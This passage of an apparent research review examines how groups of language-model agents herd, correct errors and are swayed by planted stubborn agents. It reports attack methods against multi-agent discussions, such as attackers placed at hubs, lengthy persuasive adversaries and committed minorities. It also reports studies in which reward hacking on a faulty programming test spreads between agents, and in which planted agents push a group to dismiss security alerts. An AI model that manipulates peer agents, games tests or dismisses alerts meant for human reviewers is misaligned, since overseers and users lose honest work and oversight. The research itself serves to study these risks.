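| 50% | First only | 50%, 25%, 12.5% | Two | 0.8 |
| 90% | First only | 90%, 9%, 1% | One | −0.2 |

At 5 percent, the agents barely use the false news, and the expert's knowledge passes down the line. At 90 percent, the false news convinces the first agent, but the second gives too little weight to its neighbour to be misled. Of the three settings, only 50 percent lets the outsider mislead the second agent by convincing the first.

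This only reduces the outsider's gain, sometimes to nothing. Sending false news to one more agent can raise the others' belief in the falsehood but never lower it, so the message itself doesn't backfire. An outsider that understands the group will stay away when manipulation would leave it worse off.

Self-reliant agents are safe only because reaching each of them takes a lot of resources. If sending false news took almost none, the outsider could target them all. The proof that a moderate group can be more vulnerable than a self-reliant one also assumes that agents need less than 25 percent belief in the falsehood to act wrongly, and that everyone gives their own news the same weight. If the weights differ, an agent that ignores its own news can still pick up the falsehood from neighbours who don't ignore theirs.

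In an extension of the model, agents who distrust the news rely less on their own beliefs and more on their neighbours'. Mild suspicion can therefore make matters worse for a self-reliant group, by moving it from the bottom row of the table towards the middle one, where manipulation benefits the manipulator. Strong suspicion throughout the group protects it, as long as at least one member knows the truth.

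The number of truthful agents needed to protect a group also depends on the shape of the network. With the payoffs in this example, four are enough for a group of any size in which everyone listens equally to everyone. In a ring where each agent divides its attention equally between its own news and one neighbour, the number needed grows in proportion to the ring's size.

### Learning from rewards

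Agents that can test options for themselves are harder to mislead. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that sees other agents' choices but not their rewards, and uses its own rewards to judge whose choices are worth following. The learner provably reaches the best policy, so a stubborn agent can delay it but can't mislead it permanently. In simulations, it did well even when some of the other agents chose randomly or badly.

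In that setting, though, one agent's reward doesn't depend on what the others do. When it does, a stubborn agent changes which action gives the others the highest reward, and it can drive them away from the action it keeps taking. Shah and Marden (2026) demonstrate this in *On the Fragility of Efficiency* with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

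| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

The best joint outcome is for both players to choose A, which gives a total payoff of 1. The players don't know this. Each sees only its own actions and payoffs. They use a learning rule with two moods, content and discontent. A content player repeats its action and very rarely experiments with another. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent and chooses at random until it becomes content again, which is more likely when its payoff is high. In a broad class of games, if everyone follows this rule and experiments are rare enough, the group ends up spending nearly all its time at the best joint outcome.

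The rule works here because each player reacts to the other. If player 2 switches from A to B, its payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but player 1's falls to 0. Player 1 becomes discontent and starts choosing at random, which disturbs player 2's payoff, and soon both are searching again.

In the simplest version of the rule, a discontent player with payoff u settles with probability e^(1 − u), where e is a small number that also determines how often players experiment. If e is 0.01, two discontent players who both choose A settle there with probability 1 percent. The probability is only 0.4 percent if one chooses A and the other B, and 0.06 percent if both choose B.

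Suppose that player 1 always chooses A, its part in the best joint outcome. Then only player 2 has to settle. It has a 10 percent chance of settling when it chooses A and about a 40 percent chance when it chooses B, and player 1 no longer reacts in ways that would disturb it. As e gets smaller, player 2 spends nearly all its time on B. The total payoff falls from 1 to 0.8, and player 1's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.

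This is absolute backfire, and it requires no suspicion. Player 2 would have learned to choose A if player 1 had kept learning too, but it learns to choose B because player 1 never stops choosing A. The result depends on which action player 1 repeats. If player 1 always chose B, it would get player 2 to learn to choose B too, but player 1 would earn 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Another example has three players. Their total payoff is highest, at 1, when player 1 chooses A and the other two choose B. If player 3 always chooses B, player 1 earns 0 from A and 0.1 from B, whatever player 2 does, so player 1 settles on B. Player 2's payoff then falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the total drops to 0.2. Player 2 can't steer player 1 back to A, because its choices no longer affect player 1's payoff.

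No learning rule based only on a player's own actions and payoffs can prevent this in every such game. Shah and Marden prove it by changing the other players' payoffs so that player 1's best contribution becomes B instead of A. As long as player 3 never moves, player 1 sees the same payoffs in both versions, so it cannot tell which action the group needs.

A selfish player does better by staying flexible. In the two-player game, player 1 can use a rule that keeps it content when its payoff is as high as possible and makes it restless otherwise. Its restlessness disturbs player 2 until player 1 chooses B and player 2 chooses A, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0.8. Shah and Marden prove that such a rule leads to the selfish player's favourite outcome in every game of this class if all the other players follow the original rule.

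These proofs describe long-run behavior but not how long it takes to emerge. They also assume that players can't communicate. Shah and Marden suggest that communication or coordination could make a group more robust, since players who see only their own payoffs can't detect that one of them has stopped learning.

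## Do language-model agents herd, and do their errors correct themselves?

False popularity among people tends to fade because newcomers keep some of their own taste. Groups of language-model agents seem to have less of this protection. In the closest comparison so far, the first few agents influenced later choices more than the first few people did, and false leads faded less reliably. But agents that exchange reasons about mathematics problems tend to become more accurate. None of these experiments included planted stubborn agents, so the results show how such groups behave without manipulators.

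### The music experiment with language models

Hashemi and colleagues adapted the first music-website experiment by Salganik, Watts and Peter Dodds, published two years before the one with reversed rankings. They used a song generator to make 48 new songs, so the songs could not have been in any model's training data, and showed agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a short profile with its age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music. It looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

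The researchers tested 13 models, each in 17 separate "worlds". In one independent world, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing any recommendation counts. In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents each saw the counts next to titles in random order. In eight worlds with strong influence, the most recommended songs also came first in the list. Songs have no correct answer, so an error here means that a song is more or less popular than it was in the same model's independent world.

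Hashemi and colleagues measured these errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the songs' shares match those in the independent world. For scale, if 48 songs had equal shares in the independent world and only 15 of them split the total equally under social influence, the divergence would be about 1.16. Under strong influence, the models averaged 1.19, about four times the figure for people in the original experiment. Under weak influence, their average was about nine times the human figure.

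The eight worlds also ended up with different hits, although they had the same songs and model. Which songs became hits depended a lot on the first 30 agents' choices. The table shows how closely songs' shares in the influence worlds matched their shares in the independent world, and how closely the first 30 agents' choices matched later agents' choices. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Match with independent choices, weak influence | First 30 and later agents, weak influence | Match with independent choices, strong influence | First 30 and later agents, strong influence |
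|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

With Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, later agents under strong influence reproduced the first 30 agents' choices almost exactly. Those early choices had little to do with what the model tended to choose on its own.

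Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded much less than other models. The other models diverged from their independent choices 2.4 times as far as reasoning models did under weak influence, and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Models with higher scores on a general capability index also diverged less, especially under strong influence. The test did not include the most capable models of late 2026, which may herd less on a task this simple.

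Whether reasoning models herd more than people depends on the measure. Their average divergence was higher, but under strong influence their hits matched their independent choices more closely than people's hits matched theirs. Counts also increased inequality between songs less among the models than among people, partly because the models already favoured a few songs when choosing alone.

### Do the models' errors fade?

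To test for self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking of songs with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Reasoning models didn't reliably correct themselves either.

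Correction may be too slow to show up in 720 turns. In van de Rijt's example, newcomers moved halfway from their own preferences towards the record, and 55 percent of them chose the falsely popular option. If they had moved nine tenths of the way, 87 percent would have chosen it. The false lead would still shrink, but much more slowly. Hashemi and colleagues therefore don't claim that the models' errors would never fade.

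The task's design could also sustain a false lead in two ways. Agents couldn't recommend a song they hadn't opened, and they might never open a good song with a low count. They also saw the counts again while judging the lyrics, so popularity could affect that decision too. When agents could open 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Making the non-reasoning models' output less random didn't reduce divergence.

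The comparison with people is loose. The people heard recordings of different songs, opened as many as they liked and decided whether to download them. Under weak influence, they saw the songs in a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and say they would need a matched experiment with people to rule out the effects of these differences.

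People tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most models hardly did. Some of the apparent herding among people under strong influence may therefore have been a habit of starting at the top, so the measured gap between people and models in that condition may be too small.

### When agents give reasons

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied about 10,000 groups of agents that talked to one another. Most groups had 32 agents, all running the same model (one of four fairly small ones), and discussed a single question with two possible answers for eight rounds. Some questions were competition mathematics problems. To give the agents different expertise, the researchers showed each agent the worked solution to a different problem. In every round, agents sent their contacts an answer and one reason for it, then read the messages they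 had received and reconsidered.

On the mathematics problems, the share of groups with a correct majority tended to rise as the agents talked. With all four models, more groups switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Groups also generally became more committed to their answers. Repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often went differently, so the outcome still depended partly on chance.

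El and colleagues then fitted a formula to the agents' changes of mind. The formula adds the influence of each contact's position to the agent's own leaning towards one answer or the other. In the fitted formula, a friendly contact with the right answer had 11 to 17 percent more influence than one with the wrong answer, depending on the model.

This advantage is small. In a group with only friendly ties and no initial leanings, a wrong majority of more than about 54 percent would have more influence than the correct minority. Real agents have leanings, which may be why some groups recovered from larger errors. Leanings could also account for part of the measured advantage, because an agent that can nearly solve the problem itself will follow correct contacts more readily, and the formula estimates its leaning only from descriptions of the agent and the question.

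Other groups running the same models discussed political statements, such as the claim that mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy. Their agents had profiles of individual people, including political leanings and personality traits, instead of worked solutions. Discussion moved opinion to the right in three of the four models. El and colleagues suggest that interaction can amplify biases already present in a model, so exchanging reasons doesn't always improve a group's judgment.

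### Counts, reasons and checkable answers

The two studies differ in what agents learned from one another and in whether the question had a correct answer.

| What agents see | No correct answer | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only | Songs: early choices largely decide the hits | Neither study tested this |
| Positions with a reason | Political statements: opinion drifts to the right in three of four models | Mathematics: groups become more accurate |

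Both kinds of question in the bottom row were put to the same models in the same form of discussion, but agents could check their answers only on the mathematics problems. This probably explains part of the contrast, although the agents' profiles also differed. Zafar Hussain and Kristoffer Nielbo, whom Hashemi and colleagues cite, found that across 23 models, most ways of making a model resist wrong peers also made it less receptive to correct ones. Reasoning improved both resistance and receptiveness, but only on questions whose answers the model could work out. The trade-off remained on two other tests, one of them about short facts.

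Reasons probably help too, because they pass on some of the evidence behind a choice. A count of 200 doesn't show whether 200 agents judged the song or 30 judged it and 170 copied them. But if 200 agents repeat a flawed proof, a reader may still find the flaw. The two studies can't isolate this effect, because the music agents also acted only once and in much larger groups. Hashemi and colleagues also cite studies of debates in which agents gave up correct answers.

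A group can search too little even when its members get good evidence from each other. In an experiment by Jha and colleagues, ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs and could see a peer's last choice and its payoff. In 93 percent of comparable cases with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the copied option was better than the best one the agent had found alone. Yet the group tried fewer options than agents working separately. None of the three models tested clearly gained from watching peers at equal cost, although a simple algorithm without a language model did. The reduced search resembles Banerjee's herd externality, because copying helps the agent that copies but leaves less new information for the others.

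### What a larger group changes

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) shows that a larger group can make a quirk its members share certain to win, rather than averaging it out. The agents played a version of the naming game with two words. Randomly paired agents each picked a word and gained points if they matched, and each agent remembered its last five meetings.

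Five meetings allow only 1,365 possible memories, so the researchers could record a model's chance of choosing each word given each memory. They could then simulate groups of any size without running the model again. Groups sometimes amplified their members' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference when members had none. In one reversal, Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

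In small groups, luck in the first few meetings could decide which word the group agreed on. As groups grew, one word won more often, until it won every time a group reached agreement. This took only two agents for one model and pair of words, but about 10,000 for another. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, commented when announcing the paper's publication in *PNAS* that such effects "cannot be extrapolated" from one size to another. A test with 20 agents could therefore fail to show how 2,000 would behave.

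In the music experiment, worlds of 720 agents still ended up with different hits, probably because all the agents saw the same counts, so chance choices among the first 30 affected everyone. In the naming game, each agent has only its own few meetings to learn from, and chance differences between parts of a large group tend to cancel out. Larger groups seem to remove the effect of luck only when agents don't all learn from one shared record.

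Agents don't seem to follow the majority any less in larger groups, either. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports tests of three models in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the tendency to follow the majority stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. So larger groups were at least as likely to settle on something their members didn't prefer. But earlier work by some of the same researchers found that agents follow a given majority less strongly as groups grow, so this result may depend on the model or the task.

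More agents also don't necessarily bring more evidence. Liu and colleagues measure a group's effective sample size, the number of independent opinions that would be as accurate as the group. In a simplified averaging model, 100 agents can count as 100 opinions if each hears equally many others and weighs them equally. If 99 of them hear only one central agent, who hears all of them, the group counts as about four opinions. If agents attend almost entirely to the most prominent source, the effective size stays at eight or below, however large the group.

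### Predicting a group from one agent

Researchers can ask a language model the same question 200 times and get a fresh answer each time, which they can't do with a person. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* tests whether such repeated answers can predict how far a post spreads among 1,000 agents. In each prompt, an agent saw the text of a post and how many of the accounts it followed supported it, and was asked whether it would share the post. The agents all ran one small model, Mistral 7B, with instructions to maximize engagement.

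Agents were more likely to share a post when more of their contacts had shared it, even if the fraction of contacts was the same. An agent shared a post at most 1 percent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about 30 percent of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts did so at only about 10 percent.

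Agents also got a new chance to share whenever another contact did. If f(m) is the chance of sharing when m contacts have done so, the chance that the agent has shared by then is

1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m)).

For example, five chances of 10 percent each combine to give about 41 percent. Simulations that used these probabilities instead of the language model closely matched the full populations on every network, except that two of the four posts spread slightly faster in the full populations. The simulations also predicted how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network.

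Predictions were wrong when they ignored how many contacts an agent had. In networks with a few highly connected agents, using an averaged response led to the prediction that almost any number of initial sharers would set off a large cascade. Using the measured responses raised the predicted requirement to 4 to 13 percent of agents.

An overseer could use this method to test a group before deploying it, but the method took about two million queries per post even for these simple agents, which had no memory and saw only a post and a count. Agents with long histories or varied messages would need many more measurements. The experiment also can't show whether errors fade, because agents could never take back a share.

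### Do these agents learn like Bayesians?

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, conclude that such agents behave like Bayesian decision-makers with limited attention. For single agents, they rely on a test from economics, which an agent passes if all its choices are the best available under some set of goals and some penalty for using attention. A language model that rated the toxicity of online comments passed, and the goals inferred from its choices put the highest value on recognising the most toxic comments.

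Passing the test shows that the choices are consistent with Bayesian reasoning, but the model may have reached them in some other way. An agent that didn't care about any outcome would also pass, so Jain and Krishnamurthy look for goals that satisfy the test by a wide margin.

Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that a sequence of their language-model agents always ends in a cascade, even if the agents also pass on a limited number of their private observations. In each agent, the language model only reads a text and answers set questions about it, and a separate program does the rest, including the Bayesian reasoning. The proof therefore doesn't show how a language model would learn from others without that program.

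Both Bayesian and naive learners herd, so herding alone can't show which kind language-model agents resemble. The two kinds differ in how they treat copied choices, which a Bayesian agent in the sequential model ignores. The formula that El and colleagues fitted suggests that the agents are closer to naive learners. It adds up the contacts' positions as if each contact had independent evidence, although they have all influenced one another after a round or two. An agent that follows this rule counts the same evidence repeatedly, as in DeGroot averaging. That may help explain why groups became more committed as they talked. The formula is only an approximation, and it predicted agents' next positions with 75 to 86 percent accuracy on a measure where guessing scores 50.

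The agents in that study did give some sources less weight. The prompt separated messages from friendly and unfriendly contacts, and in mathematics discussions GPT-4o mini gave a friendly contact a weight of 3.03 and an unfriendly one 0.18. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, agents still moved slightly towards unfriendly contacts. These agents could discount a source that the prompt had singled out, but calibrated learners have a harder task, because they know only that some of the agents they observe may be manipulators.

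## What happens when stubborn agents are planted among language-model agents?

Planted stubborn agents usually move a group of language models towards their choice, and planting more of them usually strengthens the effect. Researchers have seen this with factual questions, arbitrary conventions, political opinions and rules against cheating. No experiment has clearly shown either kind of backfire. But most experiments gave the other agents no reason to suspect that an agent had been planted, or no way to recognise one, so the theory's prediction for calibrated learners remains largely untested.

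### One stubborn agent in a discussion

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, agents average one another's opinions but always keep some weight on their own initial opinions. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) used this model in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* to predict how far one planted agent can shift the opinions of a group of language models.

Let s be the belief an agent starts with and b its current belief, here the probability it gives to the attacker's false answer. In every round the agent updates to

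new b = γs + (1 − γ) × [αb + (1 − α) × (weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs)].

γ measures how strongly the agent holds to its starting belief, and α measures how strongly it holds to its current one. The weights it gives its neighbours add up to 1 and stay fixed. The update is a form of DeGroot averaging if γ is 0, and the agent never changes its belief if γ is 1.

When γ is a third and α is a half, each new belief is the plain average of the starting belief, the current belief and the neighbours' average. An honest agent that starts at 0 and hears only an attacker at 100 percent moves to 33, 44 and 48 percent in the first three rounds and levels off at 50. In general, an agent settles at 1 − ψ times its starting belief plus ψ times its neighbours' average, where

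ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [1 − (1 − γ)α].

So ψ measures how much an agent's peers matter in the end. In this example it is 0.5.

The attacker's influence also depends on its position. In a star network, a central hub exchanges messages with all the outer agents, or leaves, which can't hear one another. In a fully connected group, everyone hears everyone. Abedini and colleagues define the attacker's share of the outcome as the weight its belief has in the final average of all N agents, itself included. If w is the weight that its listeners give it, the share is

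hub: 1/N + (N − 1)ψ / N,

fully connected: 1/N + (N − 1)wψ / (N × [1 − ψ(1 − w)]),

leaf: 1/N + wψ × [1 + (N − 2)ψ] / (N × [1 − ψ²(1 − w)]).

The table applies these formulas to six agents with ψ = 0.5 and w = 1/5. The third column gives the average belief in the false answer among only the honest agents, assuming they started at zero. The last column comes from experiments with groups of six language-model agents.

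| Attacker's position | Attacker's share of the outcome | Honest agents' belief in its answer | Honest answers turned from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 58.3% | 50% | 65% |
| Fully connected | 30.6% | 16.7% | 33% |
| Leaf | 22.9% | 7.5% | 24% |

A hub attacker has no competition, because the leaves hear nobody else. A leaf attacker's message has to pass through an honest hub, which mixes it with four others and the hub's own starting belief. Even if the hub listened to nobody but the attacker, the attacker's share would reach only 41.7 percent. As the group grows, an attacker's share in either of the other two positions shrinks towards zero if agents weigh all their peers equally, but a hub attacker's share never falls below ψ.

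An attacker influences the group more if it never changes its belief. If one member of the fully connected group started out certain of the false answer but then updated like everyone else, the others would end up giving that answer a 9.1 percent chance, compared with 16.7 percent when that member is stubborn. With k attackers among the six agents, the same equations put the honest agents' belief in the false answer at k/(5 + k), which rises to 28.6 percent for two attackers and 37.5 percent for three.

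Neither kind of backfire can occur in this model, because all the weights are fixed and none is negative. Replacing an honest agent with an attacker raises belief in the false answer at that position to its maximum, which can only raise the other agents' belief in it or leave it unchanged. As with DeGroot averaging, backfire would require agents that change these weights when they suspect one another.

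### How closely real discussions follow the model

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on groups of four to eight agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. The questions called for common sense or for choosing a suitable software tool. One agent was told to defend a wrong answer throughout, and every agent reported how likely it thought each option was.

When the researchers fitted the model to these reports, it accounted for 85 to 98 percent of the variation in beliefs, depending on the language model and the type of question. When they fitted it only to the beliefs up to round seven, it accounted for 77 to 97 percent of the variation in the last three rounds. The attacks also ranked as predicted, with hub attackers well ahead. The success rates in the table measure how often an honest agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions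 that all the honest agents got right without an attacker.

Some models resisted much better than others. In a comparison of five models facing a highly persuasive and stubborn attacker, the attacker's success rate averaged 49 percent against Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model, and 9 percent against GPT-OSS-120B.

The good fit doesn't prove that the agents average opinions. An agent that finds one argument convincing and then stops changing its mind would produce a similar curve, rising early and then leveling off. Attackers were often persuasive as well as stubborn, so the success rates don't isolate the effect of persistence. Predictions also improved when the researchers refitted the model after each new round, which suggests that the agents' weights or attachments shifted somewhat during the discussion. Some of that shift could be discounting, but we can't tell its direction from the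 improvement alone.

### Overturning a convention

Stubborn agents face a different obstacle in a group that has settled on a convention, because its members all expect one another to keep using it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put committed minorities into such groups, following the design of Centola and colleagues' experiment with people. The agents played the same kind of naming game as Flint and colleagues' agents, choosing between two letters. At the start, the uncommitted agents remembered only meetings in which the players had chosen the established letter. The committed agents always chose the other one.

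The critical mass of committed agents ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent of the group, depending on the model. One committed agent was enough to convert a group of 48 running Llama 3 70B, while with Llama 2 70B the committed agents had to outnumber the others two to one. The tipping point of about 25 percent that Centola and colleagues found in their experiment with people is therefore a poor guide to any particular language model.

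The critical mass depended on both the model and the letter. Each model had a "strong" letter that groups tended to settle on when they started with no convention, and overturning it took a larger committed minority than overturning the weak one. Groups running Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weak letter even with no committed agents.

A strong letter can emerge even if individual agents start with no preference. Llama 3.1 70B chose M and Q about equally often in its first meeting. But when an agent had played M against a partner's Q, switched to Q, and then met a partner playing M, it went back to M 85 percent of the time. With the letters exchanged, it went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Asymmetries like this add up over many meetings and determine how much help a minority needs.

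These thresholds are the minimum sizes for success within a time limit. For most of the models, Ashery and colleagues gave a minority 30 rounds to change the convention, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. As in the experiment with people, the agents had no reason to distrust a committed partner.

### After the stubborn agents leave

An operator may be able to withdraw its stubborn agents once the group's opinion has changed. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* tested whether the change lasts. Each agent saw a list of the other agents' current opinions and then stated its own. The experiments covered nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions.

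Let m be the group's lean, from −1 if everyone supports opinion B to 1 if everyone supports opinion A. For nearly all the models and opinions, the chance that an agent chose A followed the formula

½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is the model's own bias towards A. This is also a standard formula for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with one another and with an outside field.

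A large group comes to rest when m = tanh(β(m + h)). If β is 1 or less, there is only one resting point, on the side that the model favours. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is small, there is a second one, where the group stays in agreement on the opinion it would not have chosen from an even start. The second point exists as long as the size of h is less than

√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / β,

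where artanh is the inverse of tanh. When β is 2, this limit is about 0.27.

Suppose β is 2, h is 0.1, and 50 ordinary agents agree on A. By the paper's equations, 15 stubborn agents supporting B are enough to tip the group to B. Since h is within the limit, the group stays with B after the stubborn agents leave. Bringing it back would take only six stubborn agents supporting A, because the model's bias favors A.

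In the experiments, stubborn agents sometimes changed the group's opinion lastingly and sometimes did not. With Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents moved 50 ordinary ones from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and the group kept that opinion after the stubborn agents were gone. In a debate about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Lasting shifts were possible for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60 percent with a Gemini model and 30 percent with an OpenAI model. In some cases, a stubborn minority of less than 10 percent was enough to cause a lasting shift.

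In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) found that groups recovered after the stubborn agents were removed. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B met in pairs and decided whether to escalate a security alert to a human reviewer or dismiss it. The researchers replaced six of them with agents that always chose to dismiss, and later replaced those with new honest agents. On average, dismissals then returned close to their level before the attack, whether it had lasted five rounds or 30.

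The difference probably depends on how strongly agents react to one another. A shift can sustain itself only if a small change in the group's choices produces a larger change in each agent's own (β above 1). In Magistrali and Shani's measurements, agents passed on at most about 90 percent of any change, so a shift would fade once the pressure stopped. That estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could exceed 100 percent, but the other study also found no lasting shift in Llama 3.1 8B on the gender question that produced one in Gemma.

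The agents in the opinion study could not have discounted a peer for being persistent, because they had no memory and every agent on the list received a new random name at each step. A planted agent that had held its position from the beginning looked the same as an honest agent that had just switched to that position.

### More voices and stronger arguments

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies a single agent that reads five peers' answers and their reasons for them, then makes the final decision. The number of peers arguing for a wrong answer ranged from zero to five. The questions covered social bias, difficult academic subjects and the choice of software tools.

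Most models held up well against one or two adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed at three. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, lost accuracy steadily from the first adversary onwards. Gemma 3 12B fell below 10 percent accuracy when all five peers were adversaries. Making the deciding agent a reasoning model didn't remove the problem.

Resisting one or two adversaries isn't evidence that an agent suspects its peers. Three is a majority of five, so an agent that went along with the most common answer would also resist one or two adversaries and yield to three, without considering whether any peer was honest.

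Adversaries running more capable models also misled the deciding agent more often, and a single adversary was more effective when it argued at greater length. Appeals to credentials or logic sometimes helped the adversary too, depending on the task and the model. None of these results suggests that a larger or more insistent opposition made the deciding agent more resistant.

The design made backfire unlikely. Each peer spoke only once, so the deciding agent couldn't notice that one of them never gave way. It also couldn't know which answer a plant would favour, so if it suspected its peers, it would have to discount all their answers equally. But in the sequential model, the sudden loss at very small manipulator shares requires suspicion mainly of one side.

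### Planted rule-breaking

The studies so far planted opinions or answers, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, planted reward hacking, a way of cheating in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests. An honest agent could submit its correct code anyway or report the fault.

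In 12 networks of 256 agents, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. The other agents saw the code their six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12 percent.

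The planted cheater may not have caused all of the cheating. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, and in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from zero to 14 percent. Every network had a planted cheater, so the experiment had no network without one for comparison. Cheating also didn't always spread, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the same networks.

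In smaller teams, the grading system's approval of a cheat influenced agents more than the cheat alone. Once a shared record listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw the entry also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Agents cheated more when more cheats had been accepted.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
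| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. In all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted one, it reported the faulty test.

Warnings worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat as accepted, and 82 percent cheated when it did. In another experiment with unlabelled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and two after two warnings.

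Vaid also tested whether a planted cheater is more persuasive when it posts a message endorsing its own approach. The message made almost no difference, since 53 of 84 agents copied the approach with it and 54 of 84 did when the cheater said nothing.

This kind of influence differs from learning about a fact because a cheat that passes the test works equally well whatever its author's motives. An agent that only wants to pass therefore has no reason to discount it. Vaid suggests that the accepted label acts as permission and that the teammate's code also shows agents a method they can use.

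Another randomized experiment, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), planted a rule-breaking peer but found no clear evidence that the other three agents in each team passed cheating on to one another. They had little opportunity to do so, because agents posted messages in only nine of the 140 teams with a planted peer, and some submitted their work before the peer's message could reach them.

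### Do the agents discount suspect peers?

In the sequential model, manipulation backfires only if agents give less weight to choices a manipulator might have made. Language models can do something similar when the prompt describes a source's reliability. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that a peer's stated track record affected answers more than its professional status did in all three models they tested. Abedini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, who found that language-model agents can also infer one another's reliability through interaction. In Abedini and colleagues' own experiments, most attacks became less effective when the prompt included a trust score for each peer and an instruction to follow it.

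Agents react less strongly to evidence that a peer has done something wrong. In one of Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and that the cheater had been penalized. In another, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated.

A peer's message can also influence an agent very quickly. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents right after they had read their peers' messages and made them answer immediately. When Qwen3.5 9B changed its answer during a debate, this immediate answer matched its eventual one 65 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when it reconsidered without seeing any peers' messages. So in many cases, any written reflection on whether a peer was trustworthy would have come too late to affect the answer.

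If models were good at discounting unreliable peers, good advice should change their answers more readily than bad advice. The evidence on this is mixed. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compared unanimous peers with peers who disagreed, and reports that unanimity on a wrong answer spoiled correct answers much more often than unanimity on the right answer fixed mistakes. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined 82 cases in which an agent gave up a correct answer after reading a peer's message. In 77 of them, the agent adopted that peer's wrong answer, so the message had redirected the agent rather than merely confusing it.

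Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* that some apparent conformity occurs without peer influence. On questions that divided five copies of GPT-4o, the agents changed 37 percent of their answers when asked to reconsider alone. The researchers also compared agents whose first answers had similar support among their peers. When at least one peer had the right answer, agents, after seeing their peers' choices, changed about 33 percent of wrong answers to right ones and about 24 percent of right answers to wrong ones.

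These findings can both be true. Hao and colleagues studied disagreements that arose naturally among honest agents, whereas the first comparison depends on what happens when every peer is wrong. That rarely happens in an honest group, but a manipulator with enough agents could arrange it.

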